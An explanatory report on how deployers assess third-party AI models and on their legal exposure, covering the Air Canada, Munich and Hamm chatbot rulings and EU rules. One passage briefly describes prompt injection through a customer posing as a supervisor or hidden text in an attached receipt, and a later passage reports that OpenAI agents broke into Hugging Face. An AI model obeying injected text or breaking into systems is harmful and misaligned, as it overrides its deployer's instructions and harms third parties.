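# How organisations assess the safety of third-party AI models before deploying them, and the legal and reputational risks at stake

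## What does an organisation take on when it deploys another company's model?

Large language models are programs trained on very large collections of writing to produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Training a leading model costs so much that only a small number of companies do it, and they sell access to everyone else. European insurers surveyed by EIOPA (2026), the EU's insurance supervisor, rely heavily on such suppliers, either buying a finished product or building on a model that someone else trained. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that run AI agents, systems in which a language model carries out a task in several steps using other software. Seventeen of the teams used closed models, whose makers keep the inner workings private, and fourteen used models without training them further. Outside suppliers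 are less dominant across all kinds of AI, including older and simpler systems. They accounted for a third of AI uses in British finance, according to the Bank of England and FCA's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024).

The developer is the company that trains a model and offers it to others (EU law uses the word "provider"). The deployer is the organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. Customers or staff interact with the application, which consists of the model plus its instructions, data sources, filters and connected tools. The deployer is responsible for the application, which can behave quite differently from the model it bought.

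### From the developer to the customer

Suppose an airline wants a chatbot to handle questions about bookings and refunds. It rents a model from a developer, and its own software sends text to the developer's servers and gets text back. The developer chose the training data, trained the model and tested it for general hazards, such as helping people make weapons, all without the airline's involvement.

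The airline first adds a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any customer message. They might tell it to discuss only travel with this airline, to stay polite and never to promise compensation. These instructions are part of the model's input text, and they make the wanted behaviour more likely but, unlike code in an ordinary program, do not guarantee it. About half of the deployed agents that Pan and colleagues surveyed had short system prompts, but some prompts ran to more than 10,000 tokens (word fragments), typically where the agent dealt with clients and needed many restrictions.

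The model still has no reliable information about this airline's current refund policy, which may be newer than its training data or absent from it. Most deployers who need company knowledge use retrieval. When a customer asks a question, software searches the airline's documents and adds the most relevant passages to the input, and the model composes an answer from them. The law firm DLA Piper's summary, *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026), reports that 38% of the insurers used retrieval, 21% trained a model further on their own data, and 27% did neither. If the search returns an outdated policy, however, even an excellent model will give a wrong answer.

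Guardrails, which come next, are filters or rules that block or change unsafe inputs, outputs or actions, such as a rule that stops any reply containing a card number. Tools come last. If the airline connects the chatbot to its booking system, the model can request a ticket refund and the airline's software will carry it out, so a mistaken request results in an actual refund. Teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed limited this danger by giving agents read-only access, giving them the same permissions as the user, or requiring a person's approval at critical steps.

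| Part of the application | Who controls it | Who can see inside it | Who can test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Developer | Developer; the airline sees only what goes in and comes out | Developer in depth; airline from outside |
| System prompt | Airline | Airline, though the text also passes through the developer's servers | Airline, in combination with the model |
| Company documents and search | Airline | Airline | Airline |
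| Guardrails | Airline, developer or a separate vendor | Whoever built them | Airline, from outside if it bought them |
| Booking and refund tools | Airline | Airline | Airline, ideally on a copy of the real system |
| Customers' messages | Customers | Airline, through its logs and within privacy law | Airline, by imitating customers before release |

The first row changes somewhat if the airline picks an open-weight model, which it can download and run on its own machines. It can then study the model's internals and decide when to change versions, although the training data usually stays unknown. Three of the 20 teams had chosen open-weight models because of cost at high volumes or rules against sharing sensitive data.

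### Why neither company can do the whole check

The developer sells the same model to many customers. It does not have this airline's refund policy or access to its booking system, and it does not know who will write to the chatbot or in what state of mind. It also could not test every combination of prompt, documents and filters that its customers might assemble. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025), a framework from Singapore's government technology agency, points out that HarmBench, a public test, leaves the filters around a model out of its scoring, although its creators recognised their importance. The likely reason is that there are too many possible configurations.

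A safe model does not always stay safe inside an application. Goh and colleagues collect earlier experiments in which models became less safe after further training on harmless, widely used data, after retrieval was added, or after small changes to the wording or length of a system prompt. None of these changes looks dangerous to the person making it. A Singapore testing pilot, described in AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, was based on the premise that work on model safety is necessary but not sufficient.

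The airline, for its part, cannot inspect the model's training. It cannot check whether the model learned a rival's fare rules, how thoroughly the developer trained out a dangerous behaviour, or whether the training data included questions from a public safety test, which would make a good score weak evidence of safety. It has to infer these things from the model's outputs or take the developer's word. Contracts offer some protection. In the study by Pan and colleagues, a team that handled medical records relied on an agreement forbidding the model's supplier to train on them. Such a clause gives the deployer a remedy if the supplier breaks it, but does not let the deployer see what the supplier does.

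A newer, more capable model can also break an application that worked, because the application's prompts and tests were fitted to the previous version. One of the interviewed teams kept old models running alongside their replacements for this reason. An airline's check therefore applies only to the version it tested, and the result may no longer hold when the model changes, even if the airline has changed nothing itself.

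Emphasising the deployer's share of the work could shift the burden away from the developers of the most advanced models. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that their own framework carries this risk, and they insist that application tests add to the developers' evaluations rather than replace them. That seems right, because an airline is poorly placed to find out whether a model can help someone build a weapon, and it would be wasteful for every airline to try.

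### What a safety assessment looks for

In a safety assessment, an organisation tries to find out whether an application could cause harm and decides, before release, whether the remaining risk is acceptable. An airline that finds a flaw in its chatbot might release the chatbot with a warning to users, remove the refund tool so that it can only answer questions, or delay the release.

The most familiar failure is hallucination, in which a model presents a falsehood as fact. Insurers in EIOPA's survey named it more often than any other risk of generative AI. Air Canada lost a case over one in 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, after its chatbot wrongly told a customer that he had 90 days to claim a bereavement fare refund.

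Harmful content covers abuse and hate, and also advice the chatbot is not qualified to give, such as whether a passenger can safely fly a week after surgery. Goh and colleagues treat unqualified medical, legal and financial advice as a separate category because people who act on it can suffer physical or financial harm. They worry especially about chatbots that carry a government's authority, though an airline's chatbot carries some authority too.

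An application that can reach private records can also leak them. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 69% of deployed agents retrieved confidential data. The airline's chatbot might show one passenger another's itinerary if the search behind it doesn't check who is asking.

Models can also be manipulated. In a prompt injection, text makes the model depart from the deployer's instructions. A customer can type this text openly, for example by claiming to be a supervisor who has suspended the refund rules, or someone can hide it in a document that the chatbot will process, such as an attached receipt. Manipulation often leads to unauthorised actions, but these can also happen without an attacker. For example, a chatbot with access to bookings can misunderstand a request and cancel the wrong flight.

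How much each failure matters depends on the application. Goh and colleagues note that wrong technical figures are a serious hazard for a maker of aerospace parts, while hateful language is hardly a concern. The reverse is true for a companion chatbot. Their other example, a refund chatbot, is closer to the airline case. The company may want it to avoid any conversation about self-harm because of liability, even if the model's reply would be safe and kind. A general-purpose filter would allow that reply because it isn't harmful, so only the deployer can write a rule against it. The deployer can also write that rule badly, for example by having the chatbot simply refuse, which protects the company on paper but may do little for a customer in distress.

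### Legal exposure and reputational damage

If the chatbot does harm, the airline faces both legal and reputational risks. Legal exposure covers anything others can force the airline to pay or do. A passenger may claim compensation, a regulator may impose a fine, or an authority may order the airline to change the chatbot or switch it off. If the airline's reputation suffers, travellers may also choose not to trust it or book with it next year, and partners may no longer be willing to sell tickets through the same system.

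Legal and reputational harm often occur together, but either can occur alone. If a customer coaxes an airline's chatbot into insulting the airline, the insult probably breaks no law, but a screenshot of it may reach more people than the airline's advertising. A leak of a few passenger records can bring a fine even if most customers never hear of it. An assessment therefore needs to cover both risks, because looking only at the law would miss some of what the airline could lose, and looking only at publicity would miss quiet failures that affect few people.

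Executives have tended to think about the technical risks first. In early 2024, Reuel, Connolly and colleagues surveyed 1,000 large organisations in many countries for *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (2024). Privacy and data governance risks were relevant to 51% of respondents and reliability risks to 45%, compared with 26% for damage to the brand.

### How many deployers check, and how

In the same survey, about 88% of the organisations held that the companies developing foundation models (the large general-purpose models on which others build) were responsible for mitigating the risks of generative AI, rather than the organisations using them. That matches who is able to do the work only in the first row of the table above. Reuel and colleagues also scored each organisation on the safeguards it had fully in operation, and the average was about 35 out of 100. Only 0.8% reached the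 top level for these safeguards, compared with 9% for policies and governance structures. The scores may be too high, because they rest on answers from the organisations' own senior executives, who had some reason to present their organisations favourably.

More recent figures are higher, though they measure something narrower. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), 64% of organisations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deployment, up from 37% a year earlier. Of all organisations, 40% reviewed their tools periodically and 24% checked once. AB magazine reports that the respondents were 804 executives, academics and cybersecurity leaders in 92 countries, so they had an unusual interest in the subject.

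A sample closer to ordinary business gives a lower number. The British government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (DSIT and Home Office, 2026) found that 31% of UK businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it. Of these, 24% had cybersecurity practices for managing AI's risks. The share is probably higher among businesses already using AI, because those still considering it have little to manage yet. Company size must also explain part of the gap, since 48% of large businesses reviewed the security risks of their immediate suppliers, compared with 12% of those with fewer than ten staff.

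Security is also only part of safety, since a chatbot can pass every check for leaks and intrusions and still invent a refund policy. Hong Kong's privacy regulator, the PCPD, looked at more than security. It reported in *The Privacy Commissioner’s Office has Completed Compliance Checks on 60 Organisations* (2026) that 23 of the 24 organisations using AI with personal data had tested their systems for reliability, robustness and fairness before use. All 24 assessed risks in procurement and use, and 19 carried out a privacy impact assessment. Only five ran red-teaming drills, in which testers search for inputs that make a system fail. The sample was small, and the figures cover AI systems in general, regardless of who trained the model. Because the organisations were answering to their own regulator, the figures are best read as the high end of current practice.

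Written policies are a poor substitute for such figures, because a company can adopt one without testing its chatbot on hard questions. Forty-nine per cent of EIOPA's insurers had a dedicated AI policy, about double the share in 2023. The UK government's *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026) found that 56% of large businesses had a formal written AI policy, and that 17% of all businesses using AI had no policy of any kind.

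Pan and colleagues, who interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners behind 86 systems in live or pilot use, give the clearest account of what the checks consist of. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks with expected answers). They relied on user feedback, monitoring of the live system and A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users and compare the results. Much of that evidence is available only once real people are using the system. The other five teams built their own test sets, which could take months in regulated fields because experts had to write and label the examples.

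Human review was the main method. Of the 31 practitioners who answered the question, 74% relied on people to check outputs, and 52% used a language model to score them, often alongside human reviewers. The sample leans towards the researchers' own professional networks and dates from April to November 2025, and the researchers do not offer these percentages as fixed estimates for the industry. Still, relying on human review makes sense for the systems they studied, because about half served a company's own employees, who can catch a bad answer before it does harm. With the airline's chatbot, the customer is the first person to review an answer unless the airline arranges otherwise.

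## When is the deployer liable for harm the model causes?

If an airline's chatbot misleads a passenger, the passenger will usually sue the airline. The airline sold the ticket and put its logo above the chat window, and the passenger may not know that another company trained the model. What the passenger must prove, and whether the airline can defend itself by showing that it was careful, depend on the kind of claim. In negligence, a defendant is liable only if it failed to take reasonable care and that failure caused harm. Under strict liability, it is liable for the harm even if it took every reasonable precaution.

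| Type of claim | What the claimant must prove | Does the deployer's care matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Negligent misstatement | The deployer owed the claimant a duty of care and carelessly gave false information; the claimant reasonably relied on it and lost by it | Yes, in principle |
| Order to stop a false or misleading statement (German law) | The statement is unlawful and counts as the deployer's own | No |
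| Negligence in general | The deployer owed a duty of care and did not take reasonable care, and this caused the harm | Yes |
| Product liability (EU law) | The product was defective, and the defect caused injury or another loss that the law covers | No, apart from a narrow defence for defects that nobody could have discovered |

These are private claims, separate from any fine that a regulator may impose.

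### False information: the Air Canada case

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot answered that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the answer linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought full-price tickets in both directions and applied for the refund on 17 November. Air Canada refused, although a representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

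In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Christopher Rivers of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, treated the case as a claim for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care and negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. Air Canada owed the duty of care because Moffatt was its customer.

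Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers replied that the airline was in effect calling the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he described as "a remarkable submission". Some later commentary attributes the "separate legal entity" wording to the airline, but it is Rivers's paraphrase. In his view, the chatbot was part of the website, and Air Canada was responsible for everything on it.

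The airline also pointed out that the correct rule was one click away. Rivers answered that customers had no reason to trust one part of a company's website more than another, or to check them against each other. A third defence, based on the airline's contract terms, failed because Air Canada never supplied them. Moffatt received 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

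The decision is less useful to other deployers than its fame suggests. A small-claims tribunal's decisions do not bind courts, and Business Law Today, an American Bar Association publication, notes that this was not a court decision. In a message to fellow specialists titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, the private-law scholar Steve Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially. Air Canada also gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. Moffatt used the chatbot less than three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it may well have been an older program with scripted answers. Nobody established whether the airline had built it or bought it.

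The reasoning on care in Moffatt is the weakest part for anyone who wants to know how much testing is enough. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, but he did not discuss what the airline had done, or should have done, to check it. Air Canada offered no evidence on the point, so he had little to discuss. A deployer with good test records could at least have argued that it had been careful. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that this argument may not succeed, and that courts may be moving towards holding companies strictly liable, in effect, for what chatbots on their own websites tell customers. It bases this on only two cases, Moffatt and one from Germany.

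### Whose statement is it?

Rivers needed only a few sentences to decide that the chatbot's words were the airline's. German courts have examined that step much more closely.

On 28 May 2026, the Munich Regional Court ordered Google to stop making false claims about a publishing house and its subsidiary (LG München I, 2026). The claims had appeared in AI Overviews, the AI-generated summaries above Google's search results. When someone searched for the publisher's name with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested, the overview answered yes and described subscription traps and frequent changes of company name. It had mixed up the publishers with other businesses. The first source it listed, a law firm's warning, did not mention the publishers.

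Google argued that it only displayed other people's information and so, like an ordinary search engine, should be liable only after someone had notified it of an obvious violation. The judges disagreed because the overview put its answer in its own words and structure and made claims that none of the linked pages contained. Google could have compared the overview with those pages. Google also argued that users know they must check AI answers, but the judges thought a reader had no reason to check a complete answer that carried no warning.

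Under the German rule the court applied, anyone who directly causes an unlawful interference with another's rights must stop it, regardless of fault. If Google repeats the claims, it risks a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The publishers did not seek damages, which generally require fault under German law. A court could therefore still order a careful airline in the same position to stop its chatbot making such claims, but anyone seeking compensation would have more to prove.

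The ruling is also provisional. It granted an interim injunction, and Google was preparing to appeal in June, according to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026). In a statement added to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), Google maintained that it designs the overviews to "reflect" information already on the web. The judges left open the possibility of a narrower rule, under which a company would have to check a statement only after a complaint. Google would have lost under that rule too, because the publishers had complained by email and through Google's online form, and Google still had not checked the overview against its sources.

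Google built its own system, so the ruling does not settle whether a company that rents a model would be liable. The judges held Google responsible because it had introduced the AI, offered it to users, and was the only one able to influence the service and its algorithms. An airline that rents a model also introduces the AI and offers it to customers, but has only partial influence over it. The airline writes the system prompt and chooses the documents and filters, but the developer controls the training, and the airline could argue that the training caused a false statement.

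In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, the legal commentator Giovanni Vetrugno (2026) interprets the ruling to mean that a company offering generative AI to the public is responsible for whatever the AI tells people. The Munich judges did not go that far, but a decision two weeks earlier supports his view.

That decision, by the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, concerned Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company run by two doctors. A consumer association found that the company's chatbot described them as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, although neither had completed the training for that title. The company said that an outside contractor had developed, configured and trained the chatbot using only the company's own web texts, and that those texts did not contain the error. Of these cases, this one comes closest to the airline's situation, although the judges' reasoning did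 not depend on who had trained the underlying language model.

Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that nobody could tell whether the question, the training data or a missing safeguard had caused the false answer. The judges did not need to identify the cause, because they regarded the chatbot as a technical tool for talking to potential patients and held that the company had enough control over it. As evidence, they cited the company's response to the association's complaint. The company switched the chatbot off and had it revised with a new instruction about specialist titles and a filter that suppressed the word "specialist", after which the false answers stopped. A deployer that quickly fixes its chatbot after a complaint is right to do so, but it also shows that it could have controlled the chatbot earlier.

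Taking care was not a defence to this claim, which rested on a ban on misleading commercial practices. The judges added that Aesthetify would also have lost if liability had depended on a failure to take reasonable care. Patients considering cosmetic treatment were bound to ask about the doctors' qualifications, so the company should have expected the question and the risk of an invented answer, and it could easily have made its fix before launch. This reasoning comes close to a legal duty to test a model on obvious questions before deploying it. The judges did not decide whether the company would be liable if a user provoked a false answer with a leading question.

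The court banned the false claims and awarded the association the €260 cost of its warning letter. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the judgment was not yet final in June, and the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

Rulings against deployers of bought models are still few. A Hamburg court held Grok's operator liable after the chatbot falsely claimed on X that a German association received government money (OECD, *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims*, 2026), but Grok was not a bought product either. Vetrugno also lists a Frankfurt decision that accepted this kind of liability in principle under competition law. As of June 2026, DLA Piper knew of no similar case decided by an American court, though claimants had sued over defamation, harm to mental health, and chatbots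 that allegedly practised medicine or law without a licence.

California's AB 316, passed in 2025, removes one possible defence. As DLA Piper explains, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant may still dispute causation, argue that it could not have foreseen the harm, or claim that others share the fault. Under California law, the airline could therefore still try to blame the developer.

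### Should the law treat an AI system like an employee?

In *AI and Liability*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) argues for a general principle behind these results, that an AI agent acts for the person or organisation that deploys it and the law should treat it that way. A company is liable for inaccuracies in summaries by writers it employs, and it is bound by contracts that its human representatives sign in its name. If it could avoid responsibility by blaming software, it would have a reason to replace careful people with cheaper, careless machines.

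This argument about incentives is strong, and it does not depend on who trained the model. An airline that replaces call-centre staff with a chatbot saves the same amount whether it rents the model or trains its own.

The best reply is that comparing chatbots with employees leads to a different standard from the one Schneier seems to want. An employer is generally liable for an employee's wrongdoing, but an honest mistake is not always wrongdoing. A doctor who gives wrong advice after taking proper care is not usually liable for malpractice, so neither is the hospital. A chatbot cannot be careful or careless. If the deployer is liable for every false statement the chatbot makes, it is liable for more than it would be with human staff. Making the deployer liable only when it was careless in choosing, testing or supervising the chatbot would leave some victims of false statements without compensation.

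Employers can train and discipline their staff, but a deployer can do little about what a model learned before the deployer received it. Treating a chatbot purely as the deployer's agent could let the developer avoid paying for a defect that only the developer could fix.

These objections don't seem to undermine Schneier's main point, that an airline should not be able to deny responsibility for what its chatbot says. But even if the chatbot's words count as the airline's, the law still has to decide whether an innocent error is enough for liability, and whether the developer should bear part of the cost. Schneier accepts that the consequences could be severe. Google's overviews were wrong about 10% of the time in tests early in 2026, which he calculates would mean 16,000 false summaries every second. That figure is probably too high, because it assumes that every search produces an overview,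 but even a small fraction of it would mean many potential claimants. He would welcome the pressure that liability would put on Google to improve.

### How much care is reasonable?

Where care does matter, a court has to decide whether the defendant took enough of it. The American judge Learned Hand proposed a way to think about this in 1947, in a case about a barge that had broken loose in New York harbour. The owner had left the barge unattended, and Hand compared the burden of keeping someone on board with the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss it would cause. In its modern form, the formula makes a precaution due if it costs less than the expected loss it averts:

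B < (p₀ − p₁) × L

Here B is the cost of the precaution, p₀ is the probability of harm without it, p₁ is the probability with it, and L is the size of the loss.

Suppose the airline's chatbot has a 2% chance of causing a $10 million loss, and spending $40,000 to test it and fix any problems found would lower that chance to 1%. This would cut the expected loss by $100,000, from $200,000 to $100,000. Because that reduction is greater than the $40,000 cost, an airline that skips the test has not taken reasonable care.

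By the same arithmetic, reasonable care requires a $40,000 test only if it would lower the probability of harm by more than 0.4 percentage points. If a second $40,000 test would lower it only from 1% to 0.8%, the test would avert $20,000 in expected losses, and the airline could reasonably skip it. But a court might still fault the airline, however much it spent on tests, if it could have removed most of the danger for almost nothing by disconnecting the chatbot from the refund system.

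The loss in the formula is the loss to other people. An airline that counts only its own expected costs, such as compensation and lost bookings, will get a different answer, and it will spend too little on precautions if it expects most injured passengers never to sue.

In practice, nobody knows that the probability is 2%. One team of testers could estimate a probability several times higher than another team's, and a judge who knows that the accident happened may find it hard to believe that it was unlikely. Courts mostly weigh the same considerations without calculating. When the judges in Hamm asked what Aesthetify could reasonably have done, they listed the size of the danger, the importance of the interest at stake, the company's own economic interest and the effort of prevention. The judges did not need numbers because the new instruction and word filter were easy to add and people's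 health was at risk.

A claimant must also prove that the negligence caused the harm, which in an ordinary civil case means showing that this is more than 50% likely. Suppose the airline skips the $40,000 test and the $10 million loss occurs. The test would have cut the probability of the loss from 2% to 1%, so there is only a 50% chance that it would have prevented this particular loss. The airline was negligent by Hand's standard, but on these numbers the claimant narrowly fails to prove causation.

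A court would probably not reason this mechanically, and evidence about the actual failure would usually change the odds. Causation is easy to prove if the chatbot gave a false answer to a question that any sensible test would have included, but hard to prove if the failure appeared only after a strange sequence of messages. The claimant needs access to the airline's logs, and perhaps the developer's, to find out which kind of failure it was.

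### When a chatbot counts as a defective product

Product liability does not depend on whether the defendant took reasonable care. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and explicitly includes software among products. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that come onto the market or into use from that date. The old rules still govern earlier products.

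Under the directive, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred, and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires, regardless of how careful the company was. Courts must consider how people can be expected to use the product, the needs of its intended users, and whether it can keep learning after release.

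Claimants also get help proving their case. If a claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company does not comply. The court must also presume a defect, or its link to the damage, if the claimant shows that it is likely but the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company may rebut these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge, not just that the company was unaware of it. Member states may restrict this defence.

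Liability falls mainly on manufacturers, but a deployer can become one in several ways. A travel agency that buys a finished health-advice app and presents itself as the maker by putting its own name on it counts as the manufacturer, even if it wrote none of the code. So does a company that develops a product for its own use, which seems to cover an airline that assembles a chatbot from a rented model, its own prompt and its own documents. A company can also become a manufacturer by substantially modifying someone else's product, for example by retraining a general writing assistant to recommend medicine doses, a purpose that the original maker had not foreseen and that creates a new danger. A firm that only gives its staff another company's assistant under that company's brand probably isn't a manufacturer.

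If an airline counts as the manufacturer, the model it rents is likely to be a component, a term that includes digital services a product needs to work. The manufacturer is liable for a defective component it builds into its product. The developer is also liable if its model made the whole product defective, and the injured person can claim the full amount from either company. If the airline pays, it can try to recover the money from the developer. The developer can defend itself by showing that the defect came from the airline's design of the application, so both companies would have reason to record who made which choices.

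The airline cannot exclude this liability towards the injured person through its terms and conditions. If an attacker hides a prompt injection in an attachment and a defect in the chatbot lets it cause harm, the attacker's role does not reduce the compensation the airline owes.

However, the directive covers only some kinds of loss and excludes many that chatbots cause. People can claim for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. They can also claim for damage to property and for lost or corrupted data, but not for property used only for work, data used for professional purposes or the defective product itself. Companies cannot claim for their own losses.

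The directive would therefore not cover Moffatt's loss, because overpaying for a ticket is not an injury or property damage. It would not cover the harm to the Munich publishers' reputation either. A passenger who suffers a blood clot because a chatbot advised flying soon after surgery would have a much better case, though a court would still have to decide whether the wrong advice made the chatbot less safe than people are entitled to expect. Claimants can still bring claims for the excluded losses under national rules on contract, negligence or misleading statements.

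### Should developers pay instead?

Most organisations in the survey by Reuel and colleagues thought that developers, not the companies using their models, should deal with the risks of generative AI. The law mostly doesn't work this way, since the claims above often begin with the company the customer dealt with. Politicians on both sides of the Atlantic argued in the autumn of 2026 about whether it should.

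Economists who study liability often recommend placing a loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. If a chatbot quotes an outdated refund policy because the airline forgot to replace a document, that party is clearly the airline. If a model gives dangerous medical advice in thousands of applications, the developer can correct it once, while each deployer would have to find and block the same fault. Deployers are also sometimes too small to compensate someone for a serious injury.

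Developers can reasonably object to liability for every failure, because they do not choose who uses their models or for what. If they had to pay for every failure, they would charge all customers for the risks that the most careless ones take. A deployer who expected the developer to pay would also have less reason to test the model.

The hardest cases are those in which a model's weakness and a deployer's choice combine to cause harm and an outsider cannot tell them apart. The directive lets the victim claim from either company and leaves the two to divide the cost, which seems sensible as long as both disclose their evidence.

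In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims outside product liability. It would have made it easier for people suing deployers or developers to obtain evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, to prove that the defendant's fault had led to a harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

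On 22 October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak compared AI companies to the maker of an exploding phone charger, whom everyone would expect to pay. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gave the EU a full rulebook. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, said national governments had been reluctant and no agreement was in sight. He added that the AI Act and the new product liability rules already covered parts of the problem.

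Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act, objects that the Act's fines punish companies without compensating victims. He has a point, because the product liability rules cover only some victims' losses. A person who loses money through a false answer, or a business that loses customers, still has to rely on national law and may have to prove fault and causation without seeing inside the system.

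Recent incidents have moved the debate towards developers' liability. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the non-profit Future of Life Institute describes concern among members of parliament that neither the public nor European businesses are fully protected when large AI companies' experiments cause harm. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, after OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Such a case involves no separate deployer, so the argument for holding the developer liable is much simpler than with the airline's chatbot.

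American proposals differ on whether deployers should be liable as well as developers. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several senators from both parties want makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability when someone misuses the models. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). That description easily covers an agent that breaks into a stranger's network, but it is much less clear that it covers an airline's chatbot that quotes the wrong refund policy to one of the airline's own customers.

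## What does the law require deployers to assess before use?

The claims in the previous section arise after a chatbot has done harm. Legislators and regulators can also require a company to act before anyone uses the system, and can punish one that doesn't, even if the system never hurts anyone.

These rules can require testing, documentation or monitoring. Testing means running the system and measuring how often it fails. Documentation means recording details such as the system's purpose, the people it could harm or the version in use. Monitoring means watching the live system and acting when something goes wrong. Most of deployers' duties are to document and monitor. A documented risk assessment, like a written AI policy, does not guarantee that anybody has tested the system.

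### The EU AI Act and high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for. It bans a few uses and attaches heavy duties to a longer list of "high-risk" ones. The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, gives examples such as software that scores exams, sorts job applications or rates people's creditworthiness, but does not include chatbots that explain baggage rules.

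AI that serves as a safety component, for example in transport infrastructure, is also high-risk. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 to exclude AI used only for user assistance, convenience or service efficiency, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) reproduces the new wording.

Suppose the airline also buys a finished program that ranks applicants for cabin-crew jobs. That program is high-risk, and Article 26 of the Act lists the airline's duties as its deployer. The airline must follow the supplier's instructions, assign oversight to trained people with real authority, and make sure any data it feeds in is relevant and sufficiently representative. It must tell applicants that it is using the program. Once the program is running, the airline must monitor it and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the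 airline has reason to think the program presents a risk, it must inform the supplier and the authorities and stop using it.

Article 26 contains no general duty to test the program. The provider must test a high-risk system before release, against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. This division is reasonable for a finished product, since the provider built it and can change it, but the airline's applicants may differ from the people in the provider's tests. The rule about representative data deals with part of that problem, and the provider could deal with more of it by using its instructions to tell customers to run a local trial.

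Some deployers must also complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. Article 27 applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance. The deployer must describe how and how often it will use the system, whom the system may affect, what harm it could do them, how people will oversee it, and what happens if the harm occurs. It then sends the results to the national authority. A deployer could complete the assessment without testing the system, by relying on the supplier's description and its own judgement, but it would be hard to describe the likely harms carefully that way.

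The July amendments allow the deployer to reuse parts of a data protection impact assessment. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, requires this assessment before any handling of personal data that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The requirement can apply to an ordinary chatbot, such as one that handles many passengers' medical needs, whatever risk category the AI Act puts it in. The company must assess the risks and plan safeguards, but the regulation does not prescribe tests for the chatbot's answers.

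### How a deployer becomes a provider

Under Article 25, a company takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market, or if it substantially modifies one. A substantial modification is a change that the original provider did not plan for and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. A company also takes on these duties if it gives a high-risk purpose to a system that was not high-risk. If the airline bought a general office assistant and set it to rank job applicants, it would become the provider of a high-risk system even though it had not trained the model.

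The airline may have been a provider from the start. The Act's definition includes anyone who develops an AI system and puts it into service under their own name, even for their own use. An airline that builds its chatbot on a rented model seems to fit both this definition and the definition of a manufacturer in the product liability rules. The consequences are small for a chatbot that answers questions about baggage. If the airline built a hiring tool the same way, it would need a risk management system, technical documentation and a formal check that the tool complies with the Act, and it would have to run the tests itself.

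The original supplier must normally help a company that becomes a provider through one of these changes, unless the supplier had clearly specified that its system should not be turned into a high-risk one. This exemption gives developers of general-purpose systems a reason to include that restriction in their terms.

### The European timetable and fines

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, postponed them. Its preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and to national authorities slow to set up their systems, which together made compliance more burdensome than expected. The rules for uses such as hiring and credit now apply from 2 December 2027, as AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, confirms. The rules for AI in products that EU safety law already covers follow on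 2 August 2028. The airline's hiring program therefore does not yet trigger any duties under Articles 26 or 27 in December 2026.

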